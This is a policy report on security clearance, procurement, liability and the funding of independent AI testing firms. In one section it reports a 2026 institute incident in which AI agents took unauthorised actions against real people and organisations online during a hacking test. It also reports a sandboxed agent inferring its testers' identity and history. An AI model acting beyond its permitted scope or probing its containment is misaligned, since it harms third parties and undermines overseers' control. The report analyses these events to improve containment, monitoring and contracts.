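Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most of it is OFFICIAL. A leak of SECRET material could threaten someone's life or damage national security, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. The department responsible for a post decides which level of vetting the post needs. The table is based on the government's guide, *National security vetting*, and adds the official time targets.

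| Level | What it gives access to | Main checks | Target |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; SECRET only in exceptional cases and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | – |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Information useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites | Adds a questionnaire, spent convictions and Security Service (MI5) records | 25 days |
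| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Adds credit and financial history | 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET | Adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees | 95 days |

The baseline standard is not formally a clearance, but every government contractor with access to official information or property needs it.

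The guide sets no minimum period of residence and says only that residency "may affect" the baseline checks. But departments commonly expect about five years' residence in Britain for SC and ten for DV, because they need records they can check, though they can accept less. This is awkward for AI testing, since the field recruits from all over the world.

According to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, anyone applying for clearance needs a sponsor to confirm that the job requires it, and a contractor's sponsor is the organisation that set the requirement. DSIT would therefore normally sponsor people who work for its institute. UK Security Vetting returns applications that lack a valid sponsor. The sponsor owns the clearance, so a researcher who moves to another customer has to arrange a transfer or apply again.

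A company can sponsor security clearances itself under a scheme that assures the government of the company's personnel security. But *IPSA Policy* (2021) limits the scheme to companies that already have to supply vetted workers for government contracts, which excludes most newcomers.

Under the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), a supplier needs a separate clearance for its premises, called a facility clearance, if its contract requires it to keep SECRET material there. A company with several sites may need several clearances. A supplier can't request one without sponsorship from the contracting authority or a main contractor, according to guidance republished by Wired-Gov. The same guidance doesn't require suppliers to have facility clearance to bid for Ministry of Defence contracts. A small firm can therefore win a contract before seeking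 clearance, but it then has to wait for approval while the contract is running.

### How long British vetting takes

The most recent detailed figures, from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, are more than two years old. On 29 February 2024, the vetting service was processing 96 per cent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 93.48 per cent of new DV cases within 95 days. Only 13.78 per cent of DV renewals were on time, but the government expected to meet the target for those submitted from April 2024.

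Since then ministers have said the service is meeting its targets but have not published the percentages. In *Government Departments* (2025), a written answer, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis gave no figures when an MP asked for monthly results for DV. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, gave a similar reply to a question about the longest time a small or medium-sized firm had waited. He said detailed figures could prejudice national security. Suppliers have to plan around the targets without knowing how long a delay could be.

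Other sources suggest longer waits. In *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?*, the Home Office tells recruits that 75 per cent of clearances take up to 38 calendar days, and the Institute for Government reports that DV can take more than six months. The official targets of 25 and 95 days may be in working days, which would make them five and 19 weeks. They may also exclude the time before the vetting service receives a complete application.

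A team is less likely than an individual to be cleared on time. If each SC application has a 96 per cent chance of meeting the target and the cases are independent, the chance that all ten applications for a ten-person team will meet it is 66 per cent (0.96¹⁰). For DV, where each application has a 93.48 per cent chance, the figure is about 51 per cent.

### American clearance and foreign ownership

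American clearances take longer. A Secret clearance usually takes 60 to 150 days and a Top Secret investigation 120 to 240 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). These figures cover the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Many people wait six months to a year, or longer, for a Top Secret clearance. Temporary clearances can let some staff start sooner.

A company also needs a facility clearance before its employees can see classified material, even if they work entirely in a government building and the company stores none of it. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor the company and show that it needs access.

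The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company. The company must declare foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more, and any foreign debts, income and directors. If the agency finds that foreigners could influence how the company handles secrets, it can require anything from a board resolution that excludes those foreigners from classified matters to an agreement that puts American citizens in charge. This affects start-ups with foreign investors or founders.

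The senior manager must be a US citizen and hold a clearance at the same level as the company's. Foreign employees can keep their jobs, but they usually can't get an ordinary clearance.

The government does not charge a company for its clearance, but the company pays for a security officer's time and, if it needs them, approved computers and secure storage. A room that meets the rules for the most sensitive intelligence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, possibly more than SecureBio's $331,800 order from NIST.

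### An illustrative start-up

The table is based on an invented company with ten employees, including two foreign founders who together own 60 per cent of it. The company wins a six-month (182-day) contract, and nobody there has clearance when it signs. For Britain, the table allows two weeks for baseline checks and then adds the official clearance target, counted once in calendar days and once in working days. For the United States, it uses the ranges from ClearanceJobs and leaves out any further delay for the facility clearance.

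| Clearance | Days from signature until staff can start | Days of contract left |
|---|---:|---:|
| British SC | 39 or 49 | 143 or 133 |
| British DV | 109 or 147 | 73 or 35 |
| US Secret | 60 to 150 | 122 to 32 |
| US Top Secret | 120 to 240 | 62 to none |

If the contract required Security Check (SC) clearance, the company could manage by spending the first weeks on unclassified work. If it required Developed Vetting (DV) or either American clearance, the wait could take up most of the contract period.

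The founders are foreign, which makes clearance harder. If they had lived in Britain for only three years, DSIT might not be able to get them cleared, and their eight employees would have to keep parts of the work from them. In the United States, a foreign founder couldn't remain the senior manager of a cleared company, and the founders' 60 per cent stake would almost certainly lead to limits on their control. Few founders would accept these conditions for six months' work.

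Waiting can also cost a company more than the contract pays. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, ten employees cost about $575,000 over 60 days and $1.4 million over 150 days. A company with other customers could have them do other work for most of that time, but one that hired them for this contract could run out of money.

### What the notices show

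Trail of Bits, FutureHouse and SaferAI worked for the UK institute despite being registered abroad, and FAR.AI, also registered abroad, won the European Commission's lot on weapons risks. This does not show whether individual staff needed vetting. The British award notice has no section for clearance, and any clearance requirement would normally be in the tender documents.

The most detailed published example is DSIT's order form for RAND Europe's work on critical infrastructure. The form is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which means information in the lowest classification that needs extra care. It does not specify a clearance level and leaves the security terms to a separate schedule. Baseline checks are enough for OFFICIAL material, though DSIT could have asked for more.

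RAND Europe had to write frameworks for monitoring AI risks in energy and water, including "fragility profiles" for each sector. A detailed account of either sector's weaknesses could help an attacker. The contract therefore requires two versions of each final report, one for publication and one that keeps the sensitive parts, and DSIT decides whether to publish.

NIST's requirements for model hosting fall between those for open work and those for classified work. They could exclude a foreign supplier that has no American data centres, even if none of its employees needed clearance.

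The clearest security requirement is in a contract for testing IT systems, not AI models. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) required work to the CHECK standard, the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for companies that test government computer systems. CHECK testers normally need at least Security Check (SC) clearance. A notice can therefore require clearance without mentioning it, by citing a professional standard that outsiders may not recognise.

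### Ways to use uncleared specialists

An institute can split the work between an outside firm, which might build a simulated computer network and a scoring system, and cleared officials, who could then add the tactics of a real hostile group. NIST plans a similar approach for laboratory studies, using harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. But if a fault appears only in the classified version, the supplier can't easily fix it, and the officials may not understand the supplier's software well enough to fix it themselves.

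Institutes can also have a contractor's specialists work in-house. In Britain, DSIT can sponsor the specialists for personal clearance and let them use its secure premises, so their employer needs no facility clearance. The specialists still have to wait for their own clearance. Their employer gets paid for their time but may learn little that it can use elsewhere. In the United States, the employer would still need a facility clearance, so NIST might find it simpler to hire the specialists directly.

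A third option is for a small firm to work under a large contractor that already has clearance. The contractor can sponsor the firm and provide secure space, and the British scheme for company sponsors covers workers in a contractor's supply chain. The small firm then depends on the contractor for access to the customer and for much of its income.

Governments can avoid private suppliers by using national laboratories. No start-up could match America's nuclear weapons laboratories at testing AI models for nuclear risks. For cyber attack and biology, where much of the expertise is outside government, splitting the work seems better because institutes can choose among more suppliers and only the people who add the secret material need clearance.

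### Classified testing of developers' models

NIST says the US centre's May 2026 agreements with model developers "support testing in classified environments". Without such an arrangement, officials can't safely send a secret question to a commercial model, because it would leave the government's network for the developer's computers. The developer could install a copy of the model on a classified network or run the test on isolated machines with cleared staff. NIST did not describe the method or say how many classified tests the centre had done.

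Developers also take a risk when a copy of an unreleased model is installed outside their own premises, because the copy is extremely valuable and they no longer directly control it. They may be more comfortable with a secure government facility than with an ordinary testing firm's office.

Private testers are not party to these agreements, so a supplier could write an unclassified test, hand it over and never learn how the model scored. That would make the test harder to improve. President Trump's order for a classified process to assess cyber capabilities could have the same effect. Together, these arrangements favour contractors that already have cleared staff.

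### Security services for the institute itself

The UK institute also buys services to protect its own systems, which are easy to mistake for tests of AI models.

In November 2024 DSIT signed a £150,000 contract with Arcanum Information Security, a small or medium-sized Welsh firm, for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. The contract covers up to 20 of the institute's applications a year. If the money pays for 20 tests in one year, each costs £7,500, but DSIT did not give the contract's length in the notice, so the average could be different.

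DSIT's penetration testing contract drew 14 bids, compared with two to four for most of the institute's specialised evaluation contracts. The contract was worth much less, so money can't explain the difference. Penetration testing is an established trade, and the CHECK scheme assures departments that every bidder meets a minimum standard, which may be why DSIT could choose on price alone. AI testing has no equivalent scheme, so officials have to judge each supplier's technical ability.

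Avella Security's short-term contract of June 2026 covered security and programme support. DSIT published the contract details on 6 July. An earlier direct award to Avella, which DSIT (2025) did not explicitly link to the institute, cost £98,736 for three months, or about £7,500 a week, enough for perhaps one senior consultant. The earlier award was meant to pass cyber security expertise to a permanent member of staff. If both contracts supported the same team, DSIT still relied on the firm the following summer.

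Some of this work stays in-house. In July 2026 AISI engineers reported using frontier models to look for faulty settings on the institute's research platform. In April they had described putting an open-source AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research history. A model being tested at a supplier could learn similar things, including which government is testing it, even if the supplier's staff held security clearances.

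### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 began in environments built to evaluate AI models. Irregular, which had worked for the UK institute in 2024 under the name Pattern Labs, ran some of these environments, and one belonged to the institute itself.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking skills in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

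Testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to see what the models could do at their best. The agents did not break out of the institute's sandbox. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Some tasks also had faulty instructions that made them seem impossible to complete within the rules.

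Clearance would probably not have prevented any of this, because vetting assesses whether people can keep secrets and doesn't cover how safely they set up a test. Ordinary penetration testers might have missed it too, since they look for ways into a system, and here the route out was open on purpose.

The institute has promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it published an update on changes to its test environment and the work that remained. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier for the same things. It would need to know what an agent can reach, who is watching during the run and how quickly they can stop it. A written policy is weak evidence, and the buyer could learn more by asking the supplier to run a harmless agent that tries to contact a forbidden address and measuring how long staff take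 to notice.

An institute that has had an incident of its own will find such rules harder to enforce, but it will also have a better idea of what to ask. The institute plans to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. Suppliers could face similar reviews after an incident, with the cost agreed in advance.

### Containment, liability and insurance in contracts

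Little is public about what testing contracts now require on containment. RAND Europe's order form predates the UK institute's incident and covers research that did not involve testing dangerous models, so it is evidence only of DSIT's general terms. Those terms include detailed rules on personal data. Either side must report a data breach within 48 hours, and each pays for losses from breaches it caused. If responsibility is unclear, they share the losses equally. A contract for testing agents could have a similar clause for unauthorised actions, with a much shorter deadline because an agent can take many actions in 48 hours.

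Blame for an incident could be hard to assign, because an institute might ask for internet access, a supplier might configure it badly and a developer might provide a model without its usual safeguards. The contract should record who approved each choice. It would also need to cover the developer, which normally has its own agreement with the institute and no contract with the supplier.

For general liability, the RAND Europe form relies on a clause in the standard terms for the RM6200 supplier list. Crown Commercial Service's usual version limits each side's liability to the higher of £5 million a year and 150 per cent of the annual charges. On that basis the limit would be £5 million, about 14 times the £348,959 price that DSIT (2026) published. The limit applies only between DSIT and its supplier, so a third party whose computers an agent damaged could still sue for more.

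The form requires no insurance beyond the standard schedule, which is reasonable for a research report. Tests of agents are different because ordinary professional insurance may not clearly cover harm from a model that acted against its instructions, and insurers have few past cases to base a price on. A ten-person firm without suitable cover could not pay a £5 million claim, even if its contract made it liable. DSIT could accept liability for risks it specifically asked a supplier to take, such as open internet access, and leave the supplier responsible for following the agreed containment rules. Small firms could then afford to bid and would still have a strong reason to run tests carefully.

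## Whether public demand can sustain an independent testing industry

A testing firm with ten researchers needs about £1.5 million a year if each one costs £150,000, including overheads. Few of the institutes' contracts pay that much. The best-known testing organisations get most of their funding from investment, donations or fees from AI developers, and government work seems to add little.

### How many researchers the contracts pay for

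The Future of Life Institute reported a budget of €9.08 million for the European Commission's tender. If a researcher costs €200,000 a year, that would pay for about 45 years of one person's work. Over the three years given in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it would support about 15 people at a time across all six lots.

DSIT's £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK would pay for 33 researcher-years at £150,000 each. DSIT did not publish an end date, so the table gives the team size for both a two-year and a four-year contract.

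| Purchase | Cost per researcher-year | Researcher-years | People at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| EU tender | €150,000 | 61 | 20 for three years |
| EU tender | €200,000 | 45 | 15 for three years |
| EU tender | €350,000 | 26 | 9 for three years |
| UK research partner | £100,000 | 50 | 25 for two years or 13 for four |
| UK research partner | £150,000 | 33 | 17 for two years or 8 for four |
| UK research partner | £300,000 | 17 | 8 for two years or 4 for four |

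American non-profits must publish tax filings, which give a rough check on these costs. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists the 2024 pay of six technical staff at METR, the non-profit that is to review the UK institute's incident. They earned between $145,000 and $268,000, including pay from a related organisation, with a median of $227,000. The median researcher would cost about $408,000 with the Institute for Progress's allowance for overheads, or roughly £300,000 or €350,000 (at $1.33 and €1.15 to the pound). These filings mostly list the best-paid people, so the average researcher probably costs less.

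FAR.AI paid less. Its 2024 filing, republished by the data site Siviq, lists a research scientist and a research engineer each earning a little over $140,000. With the same allowance, each would cost about €220,000, close to the middle figure for the EU tender. Pay may have risen since then. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that AI companies' "skyrocketing" pay offers made it harder to recruit.

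Some of the money must also pay for computing. FAR.AI spent 22 per cent of its 2024 budget on information technology (IT). If Rethink Priorities spent the same share of its contract on IT, the 33 researcher-years would fall to 26.

The total for all three institutes is still small. The UK institute's competitive purchases between April 2024 and December 2025 came to £8.9 million, excluding those from the three consultancies and from Prolific, which mainly recruits participants. That is about £5.1 million a year, enough for 34 researchers at £150,000 each. The EU tender would fund another 15. The US centre's two traceable orders would fund three more, using the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 a year per researcher. METR lists 25 technical staff, so the three institutes' purchases could support about two organisations of its size, or only one if staff were paid at METR's rates.

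### What the suppliers live on

The evidence on suppliers' income varies in quality. The figures for METR and FAR.AI come from tax filings. Those for Irregular come from its own announcement (Irregular, 2025), and those for Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, come from its announcement *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). Neither Irregular nor Gray Swan appears to publish accounts.

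| Supplier | Investment | Donations | Sales | Traceable government income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | $80 million (2025) | – | "Millions" a year | £293,151 from the UK institute (2024) |
| Gray Swan | $40 million (2026) | – | More than 20 customers, amount not published | None |
| FAR.AI | – | $23.3 million (2024) | $429,091 (2024) | A share of EU lots 1 and 4 |
| METR | – | $13.6 million (2024) | None (2024) | A small EU contract, and funding from the UK institute |
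| Capgemini | Listed on the stock exchange | – | About €22 billion a year | £6.4 million from two UK contracts |

Irregular's contract with the UK institute was worth about $390,000. If its revenue in the "millions" means at least $2 million a year, the contract made up less than a fifth of one year's revenue. Irregular may have other public income, since CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* mentions government clients. But its investors put in more than seven times the EU tender's entire budget, and they will need a much larger market than the institutes to earn a return.

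Gray Swan expects to find a market among ordinary companies. It sells software that blocks dangerous behaviour by a customer's AI systems and an automated red-teaming tool, and it will use part of its new funding to sell more to businesses. Its testing for AI developers helps win those customers. Link counts 11 system cards (developers' safety reports on new models) that cite Gray Swan, and one of its investors presents this as a reason for other companies to trust it.

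Gray Swan also has close ties to developers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring the $300,000 in prizes for its latest red-teaming contest, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Those prizes are worth nearly as much as SecureBio's order from NIST. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A regulator would have to consider these ties before relying on Gray Swan's tests in a case against one of these companies, although the ties don't make the tests unreliable.

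FAR.AI received almost 96 per cent of its 2024 revenue from donors. It earned more from its investments ($610,046) than from paid work, which may include fees for its coworking space as well as testing. Its EU contract won't change this much, because even if FAR.AI kept all of lot 1's €600,000 a year, that would cover only about 8 per cent of what it spent in 2024.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and had no income from services that year. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, which could otherwise be a large expense. METR has since won a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control (the subject of lot 3), but describes this as a small part of its income. It also lists the UK institute as a funder, but if that money is a grant, it is not evidence of demand for testing services.

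It is less clear how much Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, depends on public demand. It was a partner of the British taskforce in 2023 but has no traceable contract with the UK institute, and it does not appear to have published a breakdown of its income.

Unlike the others, Capgemini could give up its work for the UK institute with little financial effect, because its two contracts equal about 0.03 per cent of one year's revenue.

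### The case that governments can be an anchor customer

An anchor customer is a buyer whose steady orders let a supplier survive while it finds other customers. The UK institute's dealings with Rethink Priorities are the best example so far. Contracts Finder lists the first contract at £232,518. DSIT then ordered private "capture the flag" tests from the organisation in September 2024. These are hacking exercises in which a model must find text hidden in a computer system, and keeping them private helps stop developers from training on them. The £5 million contract, more than 20 times as large as the first, followed about nine months later.

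A supplier whose orders grow like this has good reason to hire. But Rethink Priorities was already an established research non-profit with its own donors when it started working for the institute, so its progress is weaker evidence that the same orders could have sustained a new company.

SecureBio's experience suggests that a supplier can sell the same expertise to more than one government. The AI Office chose SecureBio months after NIST did, and it counts the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations.

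Government work may also make a supplier more credible. Irregular advertises that the UK government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, its method for scoring the difficulty of hacking tests. This could reassure a bank that can't judge the method. But Gray Swan raised $40 million mainly because of its work for developers, and Link named no government customer in its announcement. A government contract therefore seems helpful for attracting investors but not necessary.

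The most convincing argument that public demand can sustain the industry is that governments have a lasting reason to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities that private customers won't buy, and can sign long contracts for them. In 2025, DSIT planned a framework that would have supported 43 researchers in several firms for three years, at £150,000 each. DSIT does not seem to have gone ahead with it, but it would have come closer to steady demand than anything the institutes have bought.

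### The case that they cannot

Most of the orders are too small and too irregular to sustain a company. A firm with ten researchers at £150,000 each spends about £29,000 a week. Faculty's £298,630 contract for the safeguards survey, which BidStats lists as lasting 4.5 months, would cover such a firm's costs for ten weeks. SaferAI's contract to review the UK institute's risk methods, listed on Find a Tender, would cover two weeks. The firm would need five contracts the size of Faculty's every year, with no gaps between them.

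Contracts Finder (2025) lists an evaluation fund worth anywhere from nothing to £5.3 million, and DSIT gave Capgemini a contract of less than 15 weeks. Few companies would hire a permanent researcher on the basis of either.

The institutes were new and may become steadier customers, as the three-year EU contracts and the £5 million partnership suggest. But these deals also concentrate the money. Rethink Priorities holds 56 per cent of the £8.9 million left after excluding the consultancies and Prolific, so steadier demand for one supplier has not made demand steadier across the industry.

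The small number of buyers is a harder problem to solve. A supplier that gets a third of its income from each of the three institutes has to cut costs or find new work quickly if one stops buying. The US centre's repeated changes of director make this a realistic risk. More governments could start buying, but they could also share tests through the international network of institutes. Sharing would save public money and give each government better tests, but suppliers would sell fewer copies of each test.

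Government ownership of the tests, including the private tools the European Commission is buying, also limits vendors' ability to resell them. This matters little to a consultancy, which sells its employees' time, but a company that wants to grow by selling one product many times needs to keep the rights to it. That may be why Gray Swan's investors are more interested in software for businesses.

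The institutes also compete with their suppliers. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The money it spends on competitive purchases from specialists would pay for about a third as many researchers. It can learn from a contractor how to build a test and then write the next one itself. It can also hire the contractor's best people, who may be attracted by early access to unreleased models.

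The institute's salaries make it harder for it to hire researchers away from testing firms. Its top salary is £145,000, or about $193,000, and five of the six METR researchers in the tax filing earned more than that. AI companies are probably a greater threat to testing firms' ability to keep staff. An institute with strong researchers can also be a better customer, because it is more likely to recognise good work and pay for it.

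Another difficulty is that commercial testers, which have to make a profit, can't easily compete with testers funded by donations. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets out a policy of charging developers market rates where practical, while offering public bodies discounts and sometimes free work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes philanthropic money that will help it support governments, among others, in running tests. Governments benefit as long as donors remain interested, but would have fewer suppliers if the donors turned to something else.

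These non-profits can also wait longer for a contract. FAR.AI ended 2024 with $7.7 million in unrestricted funds, enough for almost 11 months at that year's rate of spending, which is longer than SecureBio waited for its agreement with NIST.

More public money would not immediately produce more testers. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team frontier models, because attacking AI agents requires more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. He thinks an undergraduate could still become competent without years of experience. If he is right, the shortage could ease within a few years, provided companies have enough steady work to train people.

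The institutes could plausibly be an anchor customer for a few teams in fields where private demand for testing is low, such as biological weapons risk. In cyber security and red teaming, developers and other companies already seem to matter more to suppliers than governments do.

### The CHECK scheme as a precedent

Britain has created demand for specialist testing before. Under the CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to carry out penetration tests on government systems. Public bodies that connected to the Public Services Network, a shared government network, had to hire a CHECK company, or one with an equivalent qualification, to test their systems every year.

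The testers could therefore sell to many councils and agencies, each of which bought again the following year. If 300 councils each bought one test a year at £7,500, they would spend £2.25 million a year in total, and losing one council would make little difference to a firm. The £7,500 is the price per application if DSIT's contract with Arcanum pays for 20 tests. A test of a council's whole network would probably cost more.

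It is hard to tell how much of the industry exists because of CHECK, since banks and retailers also needed penetration tests and the payment card industry's own rules require them. CHECK may have helped most by giving private customers a list of companies that had met a government standard. The 14 bids for DSIT's penetration testing contract suggest that at least the public part of the market is competitive.

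A similar scheme for AI could require public bodies to have their AI systems tested every year. It would create work for firms like those in Singapore's pilot but do little for specialists in testing for dangerous capabilities. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and a biology test of a model doesn't have to be repeated for every organisation that uses it.

A council also owns or rents the system it wants tested and can give the tester access, whereas an AI safety institute usually wants to test a model that belongs to someone else. Penetration testing has established methods that an examiner can check, but experts still disagree about how to measure many AI risks. DSIT is funding the Centre for AI Measurement partly to develop better measures, and a scheme like CHECK would work better once those measures exist.

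### Audits that developers have to buy

CHECK created demand through a rule that applied to many organisations, and governments are starting to do something similar with AI developers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California has chosen to keep a registry of AI auditors. A registry makes auditors easier to find and check, but it creates work for them only if a law or contract requires someone to hire them.

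In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, AP reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor can't count on the work continuing.

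This demand could exceed the institutes' spending, depending on how thorough the work is. The UK institute's competitive purchases, including those from consultancies and Prolific, came to about £14.6 million a year. Adding the annual value of the EU tender and the two American orders brings the total to roughly £18 million ($24 million). The six companies would match that if each spent $4 million a year on outside evaluation.

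The next table shows the estimated cost of different levels of scrutiny, at $350,000 per researcher-year. The team sizes are assumptions because neither the accord nor the pledges appear to specify any.

| Work at each of six companies | Researcher-years per company | Total cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audit of safety documents and procedures | 1 | $2.1 million |
| Small embedded team | 5 | $10.5 million |
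| Large embedded team | 12 | $25.2 million |

If the auditors mainly read documents, they would earn less than a tenth of what the institutes spend. A small embedded team at every company would bring in nearly as much as the roughly $11 million a year that specialists receive from public purchases. Only a large team at every company would match the institutes' total spending. So far only Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to have embedded evaluators, and small teams at those two would cost $3.5 million a year.

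Not all of this money would go to specialist testers. The large accounting firms already employ people to check whether a company follows its own procedures, so they could win the audits and hire specialists for the technical parts. Deloitte has tested AI systems for the UK institute, and PwC has done so in Singapore's pilot. They also sell many other services to large companies, which could make them reluctant to upset a developer.

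Developers might not pay some of the evaluators. METR would be an obvious choice for embedded evaluations, since it already works with developers on evaluations and incident investigations. But because it refuses money from AI companies, its donors would pay for the work. Developers would then keep their promises without creating any revenue for the industry.

FAR.AI charges developers but limits their payments to 10 per cent of its revenue. At its 2024 revenue of $24.3 million, the limit would be $2.4 million, and the fees for one five-person embedded team would take up more than 70 per cent of that. FAR.AI can accept $1 from developers for every $9 it receives from donors, governments and other sources. Public contracts would therefore allow it to take on more developer work without giving up its independence, though a €600,000 contract would raise the limit by less than €70,000.

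### Who chooses the auditor

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical. Auditors of company accounts have the same conflict of interest, and governments deal with it by licensing them and inspecting their work. A registry of AI auditors could partly address the conflict if the state removed those who did poor work.

Under FedRAMP, the American approval scheme for cloud services, a cloud company typically pays an accredited assessor to test its service, and a government agency then decides whether to authorise it. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would also leave the final decision to federal agencies, but its assessors would be government-funded research centres, which would leave little room for commercial testers.

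Another option is for developers to pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators. The public body could rotate the firms and give them multi-year contracts, so no single developer could cut off a tester's income. It could also insist on access to unreleased models, which an independent firm can't demand. The main risk is that the public body would buy as slowly as the institutes do now. The current pledges don't require developers to give up the choice of evaluator, and developers have little reason to do so voluntarily.

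Even well-designed audits could make it harder for regulators to find testers, because the AI Act's independence rule might exclude firms that earn most of their income from developers. The Commission might then have to pay some firms enough to stay out of the private market.

The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so a testing company founded now would need other income until then. Its first ten researchers would cost £1.5 million a year, more than any specialist tester except Rethink Priorities could earn from the UK institute's known contracts. Most new firms will therefore have to rely on investors, donors or AI developers, and they may have to audit some of those same developers from 2028.
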